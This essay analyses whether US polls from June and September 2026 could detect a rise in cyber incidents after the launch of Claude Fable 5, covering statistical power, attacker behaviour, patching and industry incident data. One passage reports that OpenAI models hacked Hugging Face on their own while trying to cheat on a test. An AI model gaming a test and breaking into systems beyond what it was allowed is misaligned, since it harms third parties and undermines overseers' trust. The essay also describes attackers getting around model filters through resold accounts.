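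All of these minimums are for the share of people who report an incident, which can rise much less than the rate of incidents. Suppose the rate had doubled on the day Anthropic launched Fable 5, and a survey three months later asked about the past 12 months. Nine of those months would have had the old rate and three the doubled rate, so respondents would have had (9 + 3 × 2) ÷ 12 = 1.25 times as many incidents as in a normal year. If incidents are rare, the share of people reporting one would rise by about 25%.

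For a common event, the share would rise by less than that, because some of the additional incidents would hit people already counted as victims. A yearly share of 17% would rise to about 20.8%, a relative rise of 22%.

Anthropic withdrew the model for most of June, which makes the dilution a little worse. By 15 September, customers had been able to use Fable 5 for about 80 days in total, so the 12-month share for a rare event would have risen by 22%. If attackers needed a few weeks to learn what the model could do, the affected period would be even shorter.

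A shorter recall period reduces the dilution, but it also reduces the number of victims in the sample. Gallup's 6% for 2025 can serve to illustrate both effects. Assume that incidents are spread evenly over the year, that few people suffer two, and that the rate doubled whenever the public could use Fable 5. Two independent waves with 1,500 effective interviews each, the second on 15 September, would then give:

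| Recall period | Share in June | Share in September | Rise | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5 points | 35% |
| 3 months | 1.5% | 2.8% | 1.3 points | 70% |
| 6 months | 3.0% | 4.3% | 1.3 points | 48% |
| 12 months | 6.0% | 7.3% | 1.3 points | 30% |

The best recall period is about as long as the new model has been on sale. The model was not on sale before June, so extending the period beyond three months adds only older incidents, which make both shares larger and noisier without contributing to the rise. A one-month period leaves out most of the additional victims.

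Even with that choice, the two polls would have missed a doubling of this kind of incident about three times in ten. With a 12-month question, they would have missed it seven times in ten. These chances depend heavily on the starting share, and a broader list of incidents would make a doubling easier to detect. If the starting share were 26% a year, as in the Iris survey, a doubling would be clear with either a 3-month or a 12-month question. Without knowing the cyber polls' recall period and starting share, a reader cannot tell whether the flat result rules out a doubling or only a far larger rise.

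Asking whether respondents have ever had a cyber incident would be the least suitable way to detect a recent rise, because the answers would cover decades of incidents and one summer could hardly change them.

### What a failure to detect a rise leaves open

Statistical tests of this kind check whether the data would be unlikely if nothing had changed. If not, the data are compatible with no change, but also with many other possibilities. For example, a survey of 100 people per wave would miss a rise from 10% to 20% about half the time, and its organisers could then truthfully report no detectable increase.

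An interval for the difference is more informative than the test result. Suppose, again as an invented example, that the share was 10.0% in June and 10.4% in September, with 1,500 effective interviews each time. The 95% interval for the change would run from −1.8 to +2.6 points, or from about 4.4 million fewer victims to about 6.4 million more. "No detectable increase" would be a correct summary, but the polls would still be compatible with several million additional victims. They would also rule out much larger rises, such as five points.

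A researcher can support a claim like the "no more likely" in Edelman's title with an equivalence test. The researcher first decides how large a rise would matter, for example two points, and then presumes a rise of at least that size unless the data are hard to reconcile with one. The standard test checks for falls as well as rises, and at the 5% level this means checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the chosen limits. Epoch AI already uses 90% intervals for single shares, so reporting one for the difference would take little extra work.

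In the invented example, the 90% interval runs from −1.4 to +2.2 points, so the polls would rule out a rise of 2.5 points but not one of two points. Choosing 2.5 points as the limit after seeing this result would be cheating, so researchers have to set the limit before they see the data.

Choosing the limit is partly a judgement about harm. A two-point rise is about 5 million adults, which may be tolerable if the incident is a locked account that takes an hour to recover, but not if it is an emptied savings account. Stricter limits also require larger samples. If the share stayed at 10%, a researcher would need about 2,800 effective interviews per wave to have an 80% chance of excluding a two-point rise. Excluding a one-point rise would take about 11,000, far more than any of Epoch AI's usage polls had.

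### Asking the same people twice

Edelman's subtitle mentions only June and September polls, so Ipsos may have interviewed the same KnowledgePanel members both times or used two separate samples. Repeated interviews would have changed the calculation, because differences between the people in the two samples would no longer add to the error. For example, someone who counts every junk message as an incident would do so in both polls, so the habit wouldn't affect the measured change.

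The gain from asking the same people twice depends on r, the correlation between a person's two answers, and is very small when r is near zero. If the sample size is the same and the two shares are similar, the standard error of the difference is multiplied by √(1 − r). With 1,500 people, a starting share of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the rule-of-thumb minimum detectable rise would fall from 3.1 to 2.2 points.

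A short recall period would probably produce a low correlation, since having a card stolen in May is a weak predictor of having one stolen in August. A 12-month question would produce a high correlation, because someone asked in June and again in September would be describing nine of the same months. If people remembered perfectly, only those with an incident in the three newest or three oldest months could change their answer.

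This would undo much of the damage that a long recall period does. In the example based on Gallup's 6%, the chance of detecting a doubling with a 12-month question would rise from 30% to about 70%. That is the same chance as with two separate samples and a three-month question, because in both designs only the three newest and three oldest months contribute to the error. But people forget incidents, and someone who reports a February theft in June but not in September would wrongly count as a change. Errors like this would reduce the gain.

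Some people also drop out between interviews. If a fifth of the June respondents did not answer in September, 1,500 pairs would shrink to 1,200, and the standard error would grow by 12%. The bigger risk is that those who dropped out had more incidents than those who stayed.

The first interview can also change behaviour. Someone who answers questions about hacked accounts in June may then change a password, which would make them less likely to be hacked over the summer than people who weren't interviewed. Ipsos could check for this by asking a fresh sample the same questions in September and comparing the two groups.

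## How a stronger model could lead to incidents that people notice

More interviews would narrow the range of increases that the polls could have missed, but they would not explain why the share of victims stayed flat. Claude Fable 5 could raise that share only if attackers got useful help from it and used that help against targets that matter to ordinary people. The attacks then had to succeed and cause harm that people had noticed by September. If any of these steps failed, the share would have stayed flat even if the model had made some attackers considerably stronger.

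### From the launch to a "yes" in September

Anyone could buy Fable 5 once it was back on sale in July, but its filters send most hacking requests to a weaker model. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on the evidence about AI-assisted attacks, describes these guardrails as extremely restrictive and predicts that attackers who run into such limits will move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer watching.

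Attackers can also get around a ban by buying a resold account. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) describes a grey market in which intermediaries open fraudulent accounts with AI companies and resell the access. A banned customer could use Fable 5 again this way, though the filters would presumably still apply because they run on Anthropic's side.

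Because attackers have these substitutes, Fable 5 adds to crime only to the extent that they can do more with it than with their best alternative. If an open-weight model already writes good enough malicious code, a better model behind filters changes little.

In its contribution to the Paris Peace Forum paper, the international police organisation INTERPOL says the effects of AI are most visible in crimes that were already easy to scale up, such as online scams, phishing and identity theft. AI makes these attacks faster, more numerous and more convincing. Fable 5's safeguards probably hinder scammers less than they hinder hackers, because a filter may not flag a request for a polite message from a bank. But older models could already write such messages fluently, and a stronger one would improve them only slightly.

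Attackers who do benefit from a stronger model may not use it against individuals. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of attacker, including governments, criminals, political activists and thrill seekers. Governments mostly have no reason to attack a private person's laptop, and a criminal who can break into a company can demand far more money from it than from a household. Google's data on flaws that attackers used between January and August 2026 fit this preference. Of those flaws, 14% were in security appliances and other equipment at the edge of a network, which few households own (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, 2026).

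The attack also has to work. In May, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw. They planned to use it widely, but their mistakes in carrying out the attack probably got in the way, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Google told the software's developer, who fixed the flaw. The criminals may have had no victims, even though a capable model had helped them.

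Even a successful attack on a company may not affect its customers. In July, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own while trying to cheat on a test. Epoch AI notes that the models combined at least three previously unknown flaws. The break-in happened in the middle of the period between the two polls, but almost no US adult would have had reason to mention it in September.

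When attackers steal customer data, scammers can later use it to target those customers. Stacey Higginbotham, a cybersecurity fellow at Consumer Reports, told CBS News that a scammer with someone's stolen address could pose as a lender and offer them a tempting mortgage rate. She said about one scam in five already includes some personal detail. The thief and the scammer may be different people, so weeks or months can pass between the theft and the scam.

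The technical part of an attack can be quick. In the fastest break-ins that one security company reviewed, attackers took a median of 72 minutes from first access to stealing data, according to the Paris Peace Forum. Most of the delay comes afterwards, while the breached company discovers the theft and tells its customers.

A stronger model could help attackers a lot and still barely change the poll results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI help makes attackers 50% more successful, but only a fifth of attacks involve anyone who has that help. Successful attacks then rise by 10%. If half of the additional victims find out before the September poll, the share of respondents reporting an incident rises from 10% in June to 10.5%. With 1,500 effective interviews in each wave, the polls would usually detect a change only if the share reached about 13.3%.

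### What Anthropic learned from 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's records show what attackers wanted from its models before Fable 5. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account did and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 of the catalogue's broad tactics and 482 of its more specific techniques.

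Most of the activity was preparation. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools, nearly always malicious software, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between computers inside a network they had already entered. The typical account used the model for 16 different techniques. The authors say that such a range might once have indicated a well-funded operation.

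Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They conclude that AI is making it easier for attackers to carry out more sophisticated operations.

However, the score cannot show that the number of victims rose. Its three parts are added, not multiplied, so someone who builds working malware can score highly even if there is no sign that they used it. Its designers chose this method to catch dangerous uses early, and they say the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

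The way the accounts were selected also limits the evidence. Anthropic banned more accounts than these 832 and chose the ones with enough detail to classify, which may over-represent persistent or careless users. Its detection also improved during the year, and Anthropic accepts that this may explain part of the rise in risk. Anthropic also says that more attackers are using AI, but the sample is weak support for that because the accounts were chosen for their detail and there are no totals for the two halves of the year.

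All of this predates both Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5, so it describes the situation going into the June poll. If the trend continued, incidents might have risen over the summer even without Fable 5.

Attackers also shifted slightly from a crime that people see in their inbox towards one that happens out of sight, which matters for a poll of individuals. Between the two halves of the year, phishing became 8.6% less frequent among the observations, while searching for user accounts on a compromised system became 8.9% more frequent. The attacker with the highest possible score was a group that used Claude to run much of a spying campaign. It broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and few of the people whose governments it spied on could have known.

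### What defenders did in the same months

Defenders had access to stronger models than most attackers did. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic promised partners up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to roughly four times the April number.

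One sign of this work is the number of serious flaws that software makers disclosed. Epoch AI counts entries, called CVEs, in the public catalogue of known software flaws. To keep out unreliable reports, it includes only those from 21 well-known organisations, such as Microsoft, Apple, Google, Linux and Mozilla. It also counts only flaws rated high or critical, or at least 7 on a 10-point scale. The organisations published about 1,550 such flaws in June and 2,500 in July. Their monthly record before the Mythos announcement was about 490.

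For later months, Epoch AI publishes a table that covers every organisation reporting to the catalogue, so its figures are higher and not directly comparable with those for the 21:

| Month in 2026 | High or critical flaws, all organisations | Flaws of any severity, all organisations |
|---|---|---|
| March | 2,926 | 5,923 |
| April | 2,561 | 5,649 |
| May | 3,247 | 6,824 |
| June | 4,125 | 7,815 |
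| July | 5,421 | 9,756 |
| August | 7,045 | 12,252 |
| September | 7,748 | 14,922 |
| October | 8,492 | 17,001 |
| November | 7,995 | 17,223 |

The small drop in serious flaws in November may disappear, because some of that month's unrated entries will probably turn out to be serious. Nearly 1,500 November entries had no severity rating when Epoch AI updated the table on 5 December, compared with 866 for October.

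The 21 organisations seem to account for about four fifths of the early part of the increase. Between March and July, the monthly number of serious flaws from all organisations grew by about 2,500. The 21 organisations published at most 490 in March and about 2,500 in July, an increase of roughly 2,000. Several of them, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and Cisco, were launch partners in Glasswing. One would expect this pattern if defenders with early access to strong models were searching their own products.

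AI is not the only reason for the rise. Epoch AI says people may also have become more interested in looking for flaws. In June, the security association FIRST pointed to the general growth of software and to two organisations that had added old records to the catalogue, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's total passed 100,000 on 13 November, well above the Help Net Security article's forecast of 66,000.

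Finding flaws was much easier than repairing them. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* puts the number of patches at just over 9,300. That is about 7% of the number of flaws, although one patch can fix several and developers may have started with the worst. The partners' figures come from only 33 organisations, so both totals are probably too low.

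Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck regards Glasswing as a failure on this measure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 37,966 findings that Anthropic listed on 2 November with the 217 marked as fixed. The comparison is too harsh, because most of the 37,966 were candidates that no outside expert had checked. The 217 also covers only findings whose details are public. Even so, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) shows that software maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 findings reported to them, or about one in eight.

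### Why a disclosed flaw can help or hurt

A CVE records that someone found and reported a flaw. Usually, no one has used that flaw in an attack. Google found that attackers had used only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The final proportion will be somewhat higher, since attackers had little time to use the flaws disclosed in August.

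The same article reports that attackers used 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Disclosures and exploitation therefore both increased, though the number of exploited flaws is so small that one busy group of attackers can change it noticeably. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) notes that Google warns about this. The number also doesn't measure how many people were harmed, because attackers may use one flaw against five companies and another against five thousand.

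Disclosing a flaw helps when it comes with a fix that people install. Mozilla fixed 271 bugs found with AI in one version of Firefox, according to Help Net Security. Browsers and phones usually update themselves, so many households would have benefited without doing anything or knowing about the flaws. Cloud companies often fix flaws on their own servers without creating a CVE, so the CVE count misses some of the defenders' work.

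But attackers can also learn from a patch. By comparing the old and new versions of a program, they can work out what the developer repaired and then attack anyone still running the old version. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers think AI may be making this comparison easier, and that this explains more of the rise in exploitation than newly discovered flaws do. In one case, an AI system run by security researchers found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were within a week.

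A patch may also take a long time to reach users. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports Anthropic's warning that a flaw "patched upstream", meaning by the software's developers, may still be unpatched on many users' machines. Households with automatic updates probably wait least. A hospital or factory that has to test each update before installing it may stay exposed for months, which also puts its patients or customers at risk.

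Keeping a flaw secret has become riskier too. For reports it sends from January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), the company no longer expects a reported flaw to stay private for months, because other models increasingly find the same one. Attackers' models will presumably find these flaws as well.

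Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the duplicates on the company's list as repeats of its own findings. Their rise from 2 in September to 1,670 in November therefore doesn't show how often outsiders find the same flaws, although VulnCheck interprets it as other people getting to the flaws first.

Patching can also disrupt services without an attacker. In July, Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly update, and Hendrix and Faler link a series of outages in November to the rush to install patches. Someone locked out of a bank account by a faulty update might well report it as a cyber incident. The November outages came too late for the September poll, but smaller ones over the summer could have added a few mistaken answers.

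### No effect, or two effects that offset

The number of victims depends on how often attackers try and how often they succeed:

successful attacks = attempts × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose 1,000 attempts in June succeed 10% of the time, producing 100 victims. If nothing changes by September, there are again 100. If AI instead increases attempts by 50% while better defences reduce the success rate by a third, 1,500 attempts succeed about 6.7% of the time, which also produces 100 victims. The two cases cannot be distinguished by polling victims, even though better defences prevented 50 more people from becoming victims in the second.

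Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation would also fit the polls. If defences had reduced the success rate by only a fifth, there would have been 120 victims instead of 100. From a starting share of 10%, that is a rise of two percentage points, which two waves of 1,500 people could easily have missed.

Offsetting effects are more plausible for some incidents than for others. Patches block attacks that use flaws in software, so they could have cancelled a rise in break-ins. They don't stop a person from willingly sending money to an impostor, so cancelling a rise in scams would have taken other defences, such as better spam filters or fraud checks at banks. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and concluded that AI's effects on them vary too much for a single answer. Large companies may have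 become safer over the summer while small ones became easier targets, leaving the average almost unchanged.

The simpler explanation, which requires no coincidence, is that Fable 5, with its filters on, had little effect on individuals in its first months. But the polls provide no evidence for this over an effect that was partly offset.

Ideally, researchers would compare changes in incidents between two similar groups of people, only one of which attackers could target using Fable 5. No such comparison group exists, because an attacker anywhere can reach any American who is online. Edelman's comparison can therefore show what happened between June and September, but not what would have happened without Fable 5. If the patches or the season would otherwise have reduced incidents, an unchanged rate would mean that something had offset the decline.

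Comparing types of incident could partly fill the gap. Fraud by paper mail could serve as a rough control because hacking skill hardly affects it. If break-ins stayed at 4% of adults while mail fraud fell from 3% to 2%, that might suggest something had kept break-ins from falling too. But with 1,500 people per wave, the one-point difference between these changes is only about 1.1 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The comparison also assumes that break-ins and mail fraud normally follow similar trends, which researchers could check only with several earlier waves.

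A comparison group of this sort would measure the combined effect of all the models that could help hackers, including GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.1, so it still would not isolate the effect of Fable 5. Researchers might instead check whether incidents dipped between 12 June and 1 July, when nobody could buy Fable 5. But an attack prepared in one week can succeed in a later one, and few respondents could date an incident precisely enough for this comparison.

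Mythos Preview may also have lowered the June share, which is the starting point, because Anthropic gave it to defenders first and they could have used it to prevent attacks. If attackers caught up over the summer, incidents could then have returned to their old level, and the polls would have shown this as a rise. Edelman found no rise, which is slight evidence against this possibility, but only if the rise would have been large enough to detect.

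### Why investigators often cannot tell whether AI was involved

Individual attacks would provide more direct evidence if investigators could establish which ones involved AI. They often can't because, as the Paris Peace Forum paper describes, nobody sees the whole attack. An AI company sees what a user asks its model to do but rarely learns whether an attack followed. Companies that monitor networks see suspicious traffic, and antivirus makers see which programs ran on a victim's computer, but neither sees the attacker's conversation with a model.

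Malicious code usually works the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. In the case Google reported in May, the criminals left clues that they had used AI. Their program contained a severity score that a model had apparently made up, and the code was formatted as neatly as a textbook example, according to SiliconANGLE. A more careful attacker would have spent a few minutes deleting the score and changing the formatting.

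Investigators sometimes get lucky and find evidence that an attacker used AI. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* mentions that the company Gambit Security got into an attacker's private servers and found the instructions the attacker had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. An attack that proceeds faster than any human could type also suggests AI use. But someone has to investigate closely to find such evidence, and most attacks don't get that attention. The essay cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement.

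A company that both runs a model and investigates attacks can see more of what attackers do. The May report by Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) draws on records of how people used Google's model, Gemini, and on investigations by its security firm, Mandiant. However, Google has no such records for Claude or for an open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer. An attacker can also divide the work among several models so that no company sees all of it.

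According to the Paris Peace Forum, there is also no agreed standard for recording that an incident involved AI. One police force might count any scam message that a model translated, while another might count only break-ins that a model carried out by itself. During an attack, the victim's security team also has more urgent work than finding out whether a person or a model wrote the code.

Proving that an attacker used AI would not show whether the AI made a difference. Someone who asked Fable 5 to tidy up a program might have carried out the same attack without it. INTERPOL considers AI's effect harder to establish than its use, and wants investigators to determine how AI changed the scale and impact of a crime.

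Anthropic holds the most useful records on Fable 5. It could publish the number of accounts it has banned for cyber misuse since 1 July and how often it has caught users getting past the filters. Neither number would include attackers who gave up on Fable 5 and switched to another model.

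## Counts of cyber incidents that did rise

When Epoch AI published Edelman's comparison in November, security companies, insurers and government agencies were reporting steep increases in cyber incidents. They mostly counted attacks on organisations, and much of the increase came in October, after the second poll. Both facts help explain why the polls stayed flat, but some of the increases came between June and September.

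### Security companies and insurers

Reuters surveyed 16 companies that investigate break-ins, sell security technology or insure against attacks. Most reported dramatic increases for October, many of them between 30% and 100%, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). These companies gave a comparison for the incidents or attacks they counted:

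| Company | October 2026 compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | October 2025 | Tripled |
| Cisco | Its average for 2026 | More than doubled |
| Kroll | October 2025 | Up 72% |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | October 2025 or a similar period | Up about two thirds |
| LevelBlue | October 2025 | Up 60% |
| Rapid7 | October 2025 | Up 41% |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | October 2025 | Up 27% |
| Sophos | October 2025 | Flat |
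| Huntress | October 2025 | Flat |

GuidePoint Security had five times as many calls from regular customers who wanted a response team, and the cloud security company Wiz had three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches. Such requests can rise faster than attacks because a victim turned away by one company may ask another, though each break-in should lead to only one full investigation. On 29 October alone, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had between January and June, and most of them presumably called another company.

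All of these companies sell protection or advice, so they stand to gain business when customers fear attacks. Sophos and Huntress have the same interest but reported no change, which makes their figures hard to dismiss. Sophos billed 23% more hours, though, so its average case may have taken more work.

The insurance broker Marsh received 105 incident reports from clients in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to CNA's *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows*. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large if the incidents were independent, but a flaw in one widely used product can affect dozens of clients in the same week. A comparison of two two-week periods is also weak evidence of a trend.

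The Straits Times' *AI-fuelled cyberattacks drive claims surge at Japan insurers* (2026) reports a similar rise in claims in Japan in October. Tokio Marine received three times its usual number of claim notifications, and Sompo's claims ran at 2.5 times their average for the year to 30 September. Tokio Marine still expected its losses for the year to stay within its original plan. The *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) from Resilience, a US insurer, had noted that AI agents were already carrying out attacks without a human operator, but had predicted that losses would lag behind attacks.

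### Government agencies in the UK and the US

On 24 November the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on attacks that use autonomous hacking tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* explains that programs such as ARTEX and Cairn began as legitimate tools for penetration testing, in which defenders attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Both programs use multiple AI agents to do this work and are free to download.

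The UK cyber centre had seen a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, with victims in several sectors, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026). The AI tools used in these attacks look for systems exposed to the internet and then try lists of weak passwords, among other simple methods. The centre gave no total. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says only that the centre had recorded "several" incidents involving such tools.

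The security company Infrawatch found these tools running on 8,105 internet-connected machines. This is a count of installations, some of which presumably belong to legitimate testers. The FBI also warned that attackers were using AI testing tools to launch attacks at unprecedented speed. The warning is evidence that investigators were seeing such attacks, but it includes no rate to compare with an earlier month.

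The NCSC's description of the attacks also weakens any link to Claude Fable 5. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the agency's view that the weaknesses were not new and that attackers were combining the tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Attackers using open models don't need to get past Anthropic's filters. The autumn's attacks could therefore have increased just as much if Anthropic had never released Fable 5, although some of the resold access may have been to Anthropic's models.

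Before September, the NCSC's figures had been falling. In the year to August 2026 it received 1,831 reports of attacks and gave support in 337 cases, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). Nationally significant incidents are those with a substantial impact on national security, the economy or critical infrastructure. HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says* (2025) reports that the agency handled 429 incidents a year earlier, 204 of them nationally significant.

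Unless the agency changed its criteria, the number of cases it handled fell by about a fifth and the number of nationally significant ones by about three fifths. The public could buy Fable 5 during the last two months of that year. When the agency presented its annual review on 3 November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, still spoke of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in the coming months, according to an early November edition of Whitehouse's newsletter.

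### Japan's rise over the summer

The clearest increase between June and September was in Japan. The security company Recorded Future counted 918 reports of attacks on Japanese organisations from July to September, 48% more than the 621 from April to June. Mynavi News' *日本へのサイバー攻撃報告が48％増、個人情報が狙われる背景とは* (2026) lists retailers, railways, logistics companies, schools and software makers among the victims.

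Two other companies, using different methods, also found increases. Trend Micro counted more incidents in the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Macnica, which tracks leaks of personal information from web systems, found that about 68% of the 119 cases disclosed in 2026 had come to light since July. That works out at about six a month in the first half of the year and more than 20 a month afterwards.

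The rise in incidents is much more certain than their number. Trend Micro counted 86 attacks in September, while Recorded Future's total for the quarter averages about 306 a month. The two companies evidently count different things, and Recorded Future counts reports of attacks, so its total may include some attacks more than once. Macnica's figures use the date of disclosure, so some of the leaks disclosed in July may have happened in the spring.

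Recorded Future says that criminals pay well for Japanese personal data and that more than 60% of Japanese companies use outdated systems or unsupported software. It says AI may have helped attackers, for example by writing phishing emails in natural Japanese, but nobody has confirmed that AI played a part in the recent attacks.

### What happened to individual Americans

The best check on the polls would be another measure of harm to US adults over the same months. The Identity Theft Resource Center (2026), a nonprofit that helps victims, published its annual report on 9 June, the day Anthropic launched Fable 5, so the report covers what happened to individuals before the launch but not during the summer.

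The centre analysed the experiences of more than 6,000 people. According to WRTV's *Hacked devices overtake scams for how most adults become identity theft victims*, unauthorised access to computers and phones grew from 15% to 27% of all identity compromises in a year. Scams in which people shared personal information fell from 43.1% to 36.1%. The centre's president, James Lee, attributes the return of malicious software to AI, which he says makes such software very easy to write.

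These percentages are shares of cases, so they don't show whether hacking became more common. For example, if 150 of 1,000 cases involved a hacked device one year and 162 of 600 did the next, the share would rise from 15% to 27% with only 12 more such cases. People who seek help may also differ from victims in general, since their problems are probably more serious or confusing.

If the shift was real and continued over the summer, a poll that reported only a total might not have shown it. Suppose 10% of adults had an incident in June, with hacked devices accounting for 2.7 points and everything else for 7.3. If hacked devices rose to 3.4 points by September while scams fell by 0.7 points, the total would still be 10%. Separate figures for each type of incident could reveal the shift, although two samples of 1,500 people are too small to detect a change of 0.7 points reliably.

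A month-by-month comparison of complaints from individuals to the FBI's complaint centre or the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would be a closer check. Researchers would also need figures for the same months of 2025, because some kinds of fraud are seasonal. Complaints also depend on people's willingness to report. If the proportion of victims who complain rose from 15% to 18%, for example, complaints would increase by a fifth even if the number of crimes stayed the same.

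### How many people a company incident affects

Very large increases in attacks on companies can have almost no effect on a poll of adults, because adults far outnumber attacked companies. US insurers received more than 56,000 cyber claims in 2025. Suppose that number doubled, each additional claim came from a different company, and each company had one owner who would report the incident if polled. Those 56,000 owners would be about 0.02% of US adults, so a sample of 1,500 would include an average of about 0.3 of them.

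Employees and customers can notice an attack too. If each additional incident led 20 more people to answer yes, the total would be about 1.2 million adults, or half a percentage point. From a starting share of 10%, polls of 1,500 people would usually detect a rise of 3.3 points, or about 8 million adults. A rise that large would require each additional incident to lead nearly 150 more people, on average, to answer yes.

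Most incidents probably affect few people outside the organization attacked, but a single large breach can affect millions. In July, attackers took about 33 million records from the Japanese booking service EPARK PeakManager. In September, a breach at the car-sharing service Times Car affected about 6.6 million accounts. A breach of 33 million records at a US company would affect about 13% of US adults if each record belonged to a different adult.

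Whether such a breach would have changed the polls depends on how many victims had learned of it and counted it as a cyber incident. With a starting share of 10%, and assuming the breach hit people with and without other incidents equally, the results would be:

| Affected adults who would report the breach | Rise after a breach of 33 million people | Rise after a breach of 6.6 million people |
|---|---|---|
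| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.02 points |
| 10% | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 50% | 5.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 100% | 11.9 points | 2.4 points |

The 1% row might apply if the question covered only fraud and few of the stolen records had led to fraud by September. The 50% row would require something like a letter to every customer and a question that explicitly included stolen data. The polls would usually miss the smaller breach even if every affected adult reported it.

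An attack can also reach many people without their knowledge. On 16 November, someone used the web service Optimizely to send malicious code to visitors to the websites of 178 organisations, including CNN, HSBC and the BBC. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, or ASPI (2026), lists the attack in its weekly digest. It would add 178 to a count of affected organisations but only one to a count of attacks. Almost nobody might report it in a poll, because the websites would have looked normal to visitors.

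Attacks on organisations and harm to individuals can therefore follow different trends. But this difference alone cannot explain why the polls were flat, since one or two large US breaches over the summer could have noticeably raised the share of people reporting harm. It explains the result only if most of the additional attacks harmed few people outside the targeted company, or if people had not yet heard about the larger breaches.

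### When the increases came

Several of the largest increases happened in October, so the September poll could not have captured them, regardless of any difference in units.

| What was counted | Periods compared | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked devices as a share of US identity compromises | Two successive years, published 9 June 2026 | From 15% to 27% | WRTV |
| Incidents the NCSC handled | Years to August 2025 and August 2026 | Down 21% | HSToday, ITPro |
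| Reports of attacks on Japanese organisations | April to June and July to September 2026 | Up 48% | Mynavi News |
| Incidents at Marsh's clients | Late May and late October 2026 | Up 119% | CNA |
| Sompo's cyber claims | Year to September 2026 and October 2026 | 2.5 times as many | The Straits Times |
| Cisco's incidents | 2026 average and October 2026 | More than doubled | The Business Times |

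Sompo's October claims were far above an average that already included July, August and September, so the jump was recent. Cisco's comparison with its 2026 average also suggests a recent jump.

The increases since October 2025 could have come at any time during the year. Rapid7's vice-president Christiaan Beek described "a year-long climb in volume". A steady climb of 41% over a year is about 9% every three months. If incidents among US adults had grown at that pace, and the polls had asked about a short recent period, a share of 10% in June would have become just under 11% in September, a change that polls of 1,500 people would usually miss. Even a steady tripling over the year, as at Sygnia, would have raised the share only to about 13%.

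Marsh's figures imply a faster rise. If incidents grew steadily from 48 in late May to 105 in late October, they rose by about 60% in three months. The same growth among individuals would have raised the share from 10% to between 15% and 16%, which the polls would very probably have detected. Either most of Marsh's increase came after September, or attacks on its corporate clients grew much faster than incidents among individuals.

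Timing is the best-supported explanation for the overall disagreement. The NCSC handled fewer cases in the year to August, then saw AI-driven attacks increase from September. Insurers and security companies in several countries also singled out October. The difference in units matters too, but the evidence for it is mostly arithmetic, and company data can't show whether a poll taken in October would have found a rise or no change.

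Edelman's title is easy to misread because it says US adults "are" no more likely to face incidents, but the latest interviews took place in September. Epoch AI published the piece in November, after a month that people in the security industry were calling "Black October".

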